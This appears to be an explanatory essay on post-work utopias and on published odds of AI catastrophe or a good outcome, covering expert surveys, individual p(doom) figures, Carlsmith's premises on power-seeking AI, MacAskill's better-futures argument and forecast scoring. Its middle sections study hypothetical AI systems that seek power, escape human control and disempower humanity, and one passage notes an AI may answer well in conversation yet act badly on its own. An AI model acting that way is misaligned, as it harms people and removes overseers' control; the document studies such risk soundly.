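The philosopher John Danaher is more hostile to work than Bostrom is. Danaher (2019) writes in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that a basic income could replace lost wages but might not replace the meaning many people find in their jobs. He still wants people to withdraw from work, which he considers structurally bad and likely to get worse as technology advances. The lottery studies give this view limited support. Swedish winners cut their hours, but most kept their jobs. Few, however, had won enough to quit.

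In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher worries that machines will turn people into "moral patients", who receive well-being passively and no longer change anything themselves. He sets out at length the case for a "cyborg utopia", in which people would avoid this by merging with machines to keep up with them. But according to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects the idea because it would make people too dependent on technology and would still require them to work.

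Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people leave work behind and devote themselves to games. In an earlier essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka to explain why games could be worth so much. Hurka argues that achieving something difficult is good in itself, even if the result has no use. A chess player who spends years learning to beat a stronger opponent has achieved something in this sense. People still play chess even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

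But chess players can also be useful away from the board. A society that had only games might take them less seriously, or far too seriously if they became the only route to status. Danaher replies to critics who expect a life of games to be selfish and impoverished, but it is hard to know who is right before anyone has tried such a life on a large scale.

### Being needed

The hardest objection for both philosophers is that a meaningful life has to do some good that would not otherwise happen. A nurse does such good by saving a patient, but not by repeating a robot's work for practice. Hammerton explains that Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life, also thinks meaning requires producing value in the world. On Metz's theory, people whose efforts were entirely redundant would lack something important.

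Bostrom answers that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more time to do so, and he asks why that should not be enough. Hammerton points out that Bostrom does not systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals, or show how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Someone who values being useful above all else could therefore accept all of Bostrom's predictions and still not want to live in his utopia.

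Care and friendship are a better answer than games, because people often want a particular person and not just a service. A dying man might want his daughter to care for him even if a robot could give him better medical care. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, discusses a wedding speech that a friend has asked you to write. An AI might write a better one, but your friend wanted your thoughts.

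This reply depends on people continuing to want each other's company. Greenberg says a friend told him that she still preferred discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that this was not true of all her friends. Bostrom thinks AI companions could become better company than most humans, and he is unsure whether our dislike of that idea reflects a deep value or just our upbringing. If people came to prefer such companions, they could have all the food, medicine and free time they wanted but find that no other person wanted their company.

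## The published odds of a good outcome

Bostrom's utopias begin after AI has gone extraordinarily well. Many people have published a probability that AI will go well or, more often, badly. The informal term for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe is "p(doom)". Their probability of a good outcome, or P(good), can be lower than one minus p(doom), because the outcome could also be neither good nor catastrophic.

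### How AI researchers divide 100%

The best-known odds come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* puts the number of respondents at 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

One question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The best is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as an example. The worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The 2023 results, which also appear in the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, were:

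| Outcome if HLMI exists | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% |
| Total | 75% | 100% |

The medians add up to only 75%, although each researcher's answers had to add up to 100%. For example, suppose three people each give 80% to a different outcome (good, neutral or bad) and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. The mean for every outcome is 33.3%, so the means add up to 100%.

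Researchers' mean probability was 52% for a good outcome (23% plus 29%), 27% for a bad one and 21% for a neutral one. Only the means can be added this way. The medians for the two good outcomes add up to 35%, but that is not the median researcher's P(good). Finding that would require adding each researcher's own two answers and then taking the median of the totals.

At least half of the researchers gave "extremely good" a probability of 10% or less. The mean was 23%, so the rest must have averaged at least 36%. The 52% is therefore an average of very different opinions, and perhaps few researchers hold a view close to it.

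A good outcome doesn't have to include the end of scarcity. A world with better medicine but the same rents and working hours could count as "on balance good". The futures that Altman and Musk describe are closer to "extremely good", which was given a 23% chance. Even that outcome might not be post-scarcity, since people could flourish while still working for a living.

### Counting optimists

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 68% of respondents to a 2023 survey thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. That figure is a share of respondents, not the probability of a good outcome. If every researcher gave a good outcome 51% and a bad one 49%, the share would be 100%, even though each of them put the chance of a good outcome at only 51%.

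Almost half of the optimists (48%) gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of them expected AI to have a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run. Another 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect, and 9.7% an extremely negative one.

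In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults in general, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). These percentages don't measure how sure the respondents were.

### Whether researchers have become more worried

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The answers therefore predate AI agents that could do a day's programming or solve famous problems in mathematics.

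The most quoted result comes from a question that asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment would mean that people survived but lost control of their future. The question had the same wording as in 2023, so the answers can be compared. The median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

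Opinion may have changed much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question in 2024 gave at least 10%. If about 20 of them had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The two-percentage-point rise in the mean is probably a better guide to the change in opinion, although different people took part each time.

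The researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that a non-expert cannot defer to a consensus because there isn't one. A commenter replies that a 2% chance and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to make the chance far smaller.

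A researcher's answer to the extinction question barely constrains their P(good). Two researchers could both give 10% to extinction or disempowerment, while one gives 85% to a good outcome and the other gives 20%. We therefore can't infer from the rise since 2023 how far the 52% has moved, if at all.

### What individuals have said

Well-known people in AI have published numbers of their own, mostly in interviews and social media posts.

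| Who | When | Probability and outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | February 2025 | 80% good, 20% annihilation | None given |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 75% "really, really well", 25% "really, really badly" | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | December 2024 | 10–20%, human extinction | Within 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10%, AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
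| Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute | September 2026 | About 50%, everyone dies | Mostly because of actions in the next few to ten years |

Only Musk and Amodei gave a probability for a good outcome. Musk gave his to the podcaster Joe Rogan, and Amodei gave his at an event run by the news site Axios. Neither defined a good outcome precisely enough for anyone to judge later whether it had happened.

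Both men's odds add up to 100%, leaving nothing for an outcome in between. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave the three middle outcomes an average of 68%. Amodei gives a 75% chance that things go very well and a 25% chance that they go very badly, while the researchers gave 23% to "extremely good" and 9% to "extremely bad". He is therefore both more hopeful and more afraid than the average researcher, probably because he thinks AI will change the world too much for the result to be mild. The comparison is rough because he was not choosing among the survey's five categories.

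Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Hubinger and Irving, who gave their figures after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with what people want.

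People can easily change an estimate by accident when they repeat it. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above the article says "this decade", which moves the deadline from about 2036 to about 2030. Irving's estimate is easy to misreport in a similar way, because his ten years are mainly when people will make the decisive choices, and the deaths could come later.

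A few weeks later, Irving (2026) repeated his estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, putting the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He had said in September that he did not expect the odds to fall below 10% or rise above 90% until humanity had either made it through or failed to.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, described the risk in words rather than numbers in 2026. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). By November he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.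 Should they be?*, 2026).

One reader might take "reasonable chance" to mean 5% and another 40%. Humanity could also survive such a disaster and have a good future, so this is not an estimate of the odds of extinction. Mother Jones adds that expecting a government to fall so soon is unusual even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

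Christiano had been more exact in a 2023 blog post on his views about "doom". He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building powerful AI at 20%. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in some way within those ten years. A journalist could accurately have reported either 20% or 46% as his p(doom). None of the three figures is a P(good), since a future that nobody has ruined could still be disappointing.

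### How the choice of people changes the number

A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders found a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, two and a half times the AI Impacts median from December 2024. Most of the respondents had already decided that the danger was serious enough to work on, which probably raised the median. They may also know more about the danger than other researchers. The medians alone don't show how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from selection.

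Several of them questioned whether disempowerment is always a catastrophe. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, but said that disempowerment might not make the future bad. For example, AI might govern a world in which people lived very well. On that view, some futures would count towards both the 25% and P(good).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience. Before the event, their median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, and their mean was 50.5%. AI researchers gave much lower odds on a similar question in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

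The results probably differ partly because the people in the audience had chosen to attend. They answered more than two years later, when AI was far more capable, and they chose from ranges instead of writing a number. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the question, which may have led the audience to leave out laws that could prevent a disaster, while the researchers were free to count on such laws. As a commenter on Hanania's post points out, some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will restrict the technology.

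Even among experts, the choice of group can change the probability of catastrophe much more than the probability of a good outcome. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 a question with five possible outcomes, like the AI Impacts one. Overall, the experts gave about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave the worst outcome a 24% chance, while the 29 respondents from among the hundred most-cited AI authors gave it 8%. The two groups' figures for a good outcome were fairly close, at 53% and 60%.

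Even in a small survey, individual estimates can differ widely. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give an estimate. An average would leave out the people who refused to give a number, although their view may be reasonable.

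People who work at the leading AI companies are hard to sample fairly. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and Portfolio reports that this method probably reaches too few people at these companies, which now publish less. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. Palisade says the twelve are not representative, because it used its own contacts and members of safety teams were more likely to agree to an interview.

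### The people who did not reply

In 2023, about 15% of the researchers invited by AI Impacts replied. In 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate leaves room for a large error, though it does not make a result wrong. The people who replied in 2024 gave extinction or disempowerment a mean probability of about 18%. The mean for everyone invited would be about 6% if those who didn't reply would have averaged 5%, and about 24% if they would have averaged 25%.

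A reader commenting on Grace's forum post about the 2023 results (*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, 2024) objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and that their answers would probably have been different. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this by revealing little about the survey's content in the invitation and by paying people to take part. People who did not know that the survey covered extinction could not have skipped it for that reason, but a researcher bored by all speculation about the future might still have ignored it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

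Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, while only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

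AI researchers are also not necessarily good forecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave much lower odds of extinction from AI than AI experts did.

### How the wording changes the number

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticised the 2023 survey's questions in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said many of them reflected the point of view of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some required researchers to assume that HLMI would exist, which not all of them believe. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions, and that a careful analysis of particular risks would be more useful. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider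 existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover this.

Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to the five-outcome question, because a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible still has to divide 100% among its effects. This affects the 52% as well as the figures for bad outcomes. That point does not apply to the separate question on extinction and disempowerment, which covers future AI advances of any kind. Grace's reply is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it does not show that the answers are accurate.

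The 2023 answers suggest that a question's format strongly affects the odds people give. Researchers gave a mean of 9% to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as an example, when it was one of five outcomes listed. When asked only about extinction or disempowerment, they gave a mean of 16.2%. Part of the gap may arise because some people don't consider disempowerment extremely bad. But the five-outcome question assumes HLMI, which ought to make extinction more likely, and its "extremely bad" category could also include other disasters. People may give an outcome more weight when they consider it alone. If so, a question about good outcomes alone might produce a P(good) higher than 52%.

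Some answers were also inconsistent with each other. In 2023, some researchers estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%. Others estimated the probability that AI would cause either outcome in any way, and their median was only 5%, although the broader probability can't be lower than the narrower one. Because different researchers answered each question, no one had to reconcile the two estimates.

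Wording has its largest effect on forecast dates. In 2023, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated this for every occupation. Their combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be 69 years later.

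The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey, from 2042 to 2098. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why it is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may contribute. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both kinds of answer from 2023 into a single forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

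The change over time is easier to trust than any of the dates. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016, so answers to the same wording can be compared across several surveys. Researchers expected automation sooner each time. The date for tasks moved from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 and then 2042, and the date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116 and then 2098.

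These dates also affect how to read the 52%, because respondents to the five-outcome question were told only that HLMI will exist at some point. A researcher who has 2047 in mind may doubt that governments could set up new taxes and safety rules in time, while one who has 2116 in mind can assume that governments will have almost a century. The two could agree about how AI works and still give very different odds of a good outcome.

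## Working out the odds step by step

If a forecaster puts p(doom) at 15%, P(good) is less than 85%, because some futures avoid doom without being good. AI could stall and leave people about as rich as they are now. A few owners could become enormously rich while everyone else gets by on handouts. A government might use AI to feed and house everybody, and also to watch them. Or life might turn out only slightly better than it is today.

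### What a forecast has to specify

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that "AI will end poverty". To make that a usable forecast, she has to say what counts as ending poverty, for whom, and by when. She might mean that by 2050 at least 95% of the people in every country can get adequate food, housing and medical care without working for them.

She also has to choose what to compare the outcome with. People in 2050 will probably be richer than people today even if AI improves no further, so an outcome can be better than the present without AI being the cause. Finally, she has to state any condition her odds depend on. If she gives a 40% chance of a good outcome provided that machines can do all human work by 2050, and a 50% chance that they can, this scenario adds only 20 percentage points to her overall forecast.

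Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the risk of catastrophe is *p* in every year, avoiding it for *n* years means escaping *n* times in a row. The total risk *P* over the whole period then satisfies

1 − *P* = (1 − *p*)^*n*

Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is equivalent to a risk of more than 1.05% a year. The AI safety leaders' median of 25% by 2100, spread over 74 years, is about 0.39% a year. If a yearly risk of 1.05% lasted until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%.

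The formula assumes a constant risk, but the risk may change over time. Someone who expects nearly all the danger to fall in the few years when AI overtakes people could put the risk at 10% for the next decade and barely higher for the whole century. The yearly figure is useful for comparing forecasts, but it is a poor basis for extending them to longer periods.

The definition of a good outcome needs to specify how long it must last as well as when it must arrive. A society that ended scarcity in 2040 and then had a 0.5% chance each year of falling back into it would have about a 74% chance of reaching 2100 without doing so.

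### A chain of four conditions

One way to estimate P(good) is to list what has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a good outcome requires that humanity avoids catastrophe (*C*), that output grows enough to meet everyone's needs (*G*), that people share it broadly (*S*), and that they live under institutions they would endorse (*E*). Then

P(good) = P(*C*) × P(*G* | *C*) × P(*S* | *C*, *G*) × P(*E* | *C*, *G*, *S*)

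The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only if the earlier steps have gone well. The table shows the calculation for two imaginary forecasters.

| Step | Cautious forecaster | Hopeful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 85% | 95% |
| Enough growth, given no catastrophe | 60% | 80% |
| Broad sharing, given both | 60% | 80% |
| Institutions people endorse, given all three | 70% | 85% |
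| P(good) | 21% | 52% |

The two forecasters differ by at most 20 percentage points at each step, yet the hopeful forecaster's P(good) is more than twice as high. The cautious forecaster's p(doom) is only 15%. She gives 34% to futures without enough growth, 20% to futures where a few people keep the gains, and 9% to futures where everyone is provided for under institutions they would reject.

The forecasters' different odds of catastrophe explain little of the gap between their P(good) estimates. If the cautious forecaster cut her p(doom) from 15% to 5% and changed nothing else, her P(good) would rise from 21% to 24%. With a p(doom) of zero, it would still be only 25%.

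### How a chain can mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2% overall. Yudkowsky revisited the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* after Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

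The result alone does not discredit a 2% forecast, but the gap between 25% and 74% suggests a specific mistake. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances of winning the fifth should rise. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks people rarely raise those chances enough when they only imagine the earlier wins.

The steps towards a good future are probably linked in a similar way. Suppose half of possible worlds are well governed and have a 90% chance of passing each of four steps, while the other half have a 30% chance at each. The average chance at each step is 60%, and multiplying that across four steps gives 13%. But the well-governed worlds pass all four steps about 66% of the time and the others about 1% of the time, so the true chance of passing all four is about 33%.

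Links between the steps can also lower the odds. Full automation would speed up growth and take away workers' power to demand a share of it, so broad sharing may be less likely in a world with very fast growth.

Another mistake is to leave out other routes to the same outcome. In her chain, the cautious forecaster assigns zero probability to a good future with slow growth, although a rich country could meet everyone's needs by sharing what it already produces. If a tenth of her slow-growth futures were good, her P(good) would be about 25% instead of 21%.

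Long chains also lower the estimate of the final outcome, because people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, while ten at 97% multiply to 74%, and few people can tell a 90% chance from a 97% one. Someone who used one long chain for catastrophe and another for a good outcome could understate both and leave too much probability for the futures in between.

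Yudkowsky advises against this kind of reasoning altogether. He also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he saw only one main route to success. He argued that listing the steps stops people from assuming that a plan will go smoothly. Businesses use the same method to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the total.

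Kaufman is right that multiplying the probabilities is sound when every step is necessary and every probability is conditional on the earlier steps. But forecasters can't check each step against thousands of AI transitions, as a business can against thousands of customers. They can at least also guess the final probability directly and, if the two answers differ, look for the reason.

### Carlsmith's six premises

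In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the method to catastrophe. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with faulty goals might try to take it from people. He estimated the chance that by 2070 this would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential.

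Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve reviewers' responses, some of them added later. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, with a median of about 3%. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports how superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, answered the same questions. The table compares the superforecasters' figures with those of Carlsmith, Thorstad and another reviewer, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

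| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
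| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters' direct estimate is about five times the product of their medians, and Kokotajlo's is about one and a half times the product of his own figures. Some of the gap may come from catastrophes that can happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith's example is someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore calls his figure a lower bound for this type of catastrophe and says he would add a percentage point or two.

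His estimate was also unstable. It ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Being certain of the first premise would have raised the product only to about 8%, so he had probably become more worried about later steps or other routes too.

Using fewer steps does not remove the disagreement. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, a figure he considers a little low.

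Thorstad's very low figure comes mainly from the third and fifth premises. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes an AI likely to seize it. Thorstad finds money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. To seize power, an AI would have to care so little about such things that it would disempower humanity to get what it wanted.

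Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said no on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about more capable systems, because an AI that gives the right answer in conversation may still behave badly when it pursues a task on its own.

The superforecasters' most surprising disagreement with Carlsmith is over the last premise. They give only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, while he gives 95% and regards the question as largely one of ethics. Using his figure would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5% without changing what they expect to happen.

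They also estimated that if AGI exists by 2070, there is a 6% chance that it escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so this route adds about 2.4 percentage points to the overall risk.

Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% leaves 95% for all other outcomes. In more than a third of that 95%, nobody can build or afford such systems by 2070, so AI may not have ended scarcity.

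### How much survival leaves out

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who care about the future focus too much on whether humanity survives and too little on what happens if it does. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) multiplies two numbers, *Surviving* and *Flourishing*. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would leave the future almost worthless. *Flourishing* is the average value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best it could realistically achieve.

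MacAskill puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it by 2 percentage points, to 10%. Perfecting every future in which humanity survives would raise it by 72 points, to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

The 10% is the average value of surviving futures relative to the best possible one, not the probability of a good outcome. Every surviving future could be worth a tenth of the best, or one in ten could be the best possible and the rest worthless. If a "good" outcome must have at least half the value of the best, its probability given survival is zero in the first case and 10% in the second.

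In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why Flourishing might be so low. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.1 if it is as good as a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5.

The main argument is that one serious mistake could waste most of a future's value, even if the people living in it were content. Many people in past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. A future society might own digital minds and treat them as software, even though they have feelings. Or it might give them the vote and, because they outnumber humans, lose something important about human values. People who disagree about ethics will disagree about which of these is the mistake, so no choice is safe on every view.

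Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by multiplying independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average future is worth only about 0.03. Even a future that scored 0.8 on all five would be worth about 0.33.

This model has the same weaknesses as other long chains. Each added factor lowers the value, and a society wise enough to get one thing right is more likely to get the others right. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that a narrow target is not necessarily an unlikely one, because people might work out what is best and steer towards it, or make bargains that give most moral views much of what they want.

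Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) considers steps whose odds are linked. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Flourishing averages 10% and the risk of catastrophe averages 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9%.

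A more basic objection is that the standard is too high. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, with no war and very little suffering. Many readers would call that a complete success. On a moral view in which value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use, it is worth almost nothing compared with what a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies could achieve.

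On that view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. Many people will find this harder to accept than the claim about utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that it can seem fanatical, and they consider views that put a ceiling on value, but they find most of these demanding too. For example, if the good and the bad in a future count separately and each has a ceiling, a tiny proportion of suffering in a vast civilisation can cancel most of the good. They identify one kind of view that is easy to satisfy, but think it has serious problems.

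MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody yet knows how to make the distant future much better. That is a reason to doubt whether working on Flourishing is the best use of effort, but it does not make a good future more likely.

### One set of beliefs, several answers

The table uses the cautious forecaster's original chain and changes only the standard for a good outcome.

| What counts as "good" | Her P(good) |
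|---|---|
| Humanity avoids catastrophe | 85% |
| It also produces enough for everyone | 51% |
| People also share the output broadly | 31% |
| They also live under institutions they endorse | 21% |
| The future is worth at least half of the best feasible one, with value proportional to resources | Perhaps close to 0% |

The last figure depends on whether any of her good futures go far beyond common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which that utopia is worth 0.0001 on one moral view and 0.8 on two others. Two people who were certain it would happen, but held different moral views, could therefore disagree completely about the chance of a mostly great future, with one putting it at 0% and the other at 100%. Averaging the three views with equal weight gives the utopia a value of about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But there is no agreed way to compare values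 across moral views, and another method could give a value too low to count.

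## How such odds can be tested and calibrated

Forecasters normally test a forecast by defining what counts as a good outcome, setting a date, and scoring the forecast when that date arrives. For AI, this could take decades, and nobody could score the forecast if humanity went extinct.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To be useful, she also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to take an umbrella.

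The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance that AI turns out well scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Squaring the gap makes honesty pay. If her true credence is *p* and she reports *q*, she expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

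She can't change the last term, so she does best by reporting *q* = *p*. With a credence of 80%, she expects a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 80% and 0.20 if she claims to be certain. Without the squaring, she would expect 0.32 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for claiming certainty, so she would do better by exaggerating.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The 80% forecast gets a penalty of 0.22 if AI turns out well and 1.61 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. When an event happens, someone who gave it 0.1% gets a Brier penalty of 0.998, hardly worse than the 0.980 of someone who gave it 1%. Their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 4.6, and someone who gave it 0% gets an infinite one.

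Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open therefore ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

### Why one outcome says so little

Suppose one forecaster gives a good outcome an 80% chance, another gives it 50%, and AI turns out well. The first forecaster gets the better score, but the result was only 1.6 times as likely under her forecast as under the other. Someone who had trusted them equally should now be about 62% confident that her odds were better.

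Doing better takes many similar events, but there will be only one transition to advanced AI. Suppose a forecaster gives each event in a series a 10% chance, but the true rate is 5%. A statistician would need about 180 events to have an 80% chance of catching the mistake, with a 5% risk of rejecting a correct 10% forecast. About 18 events would happen at a 10% rate and about 9 at a 5% rate, and she would reject the forecast if 11 or fewer did.

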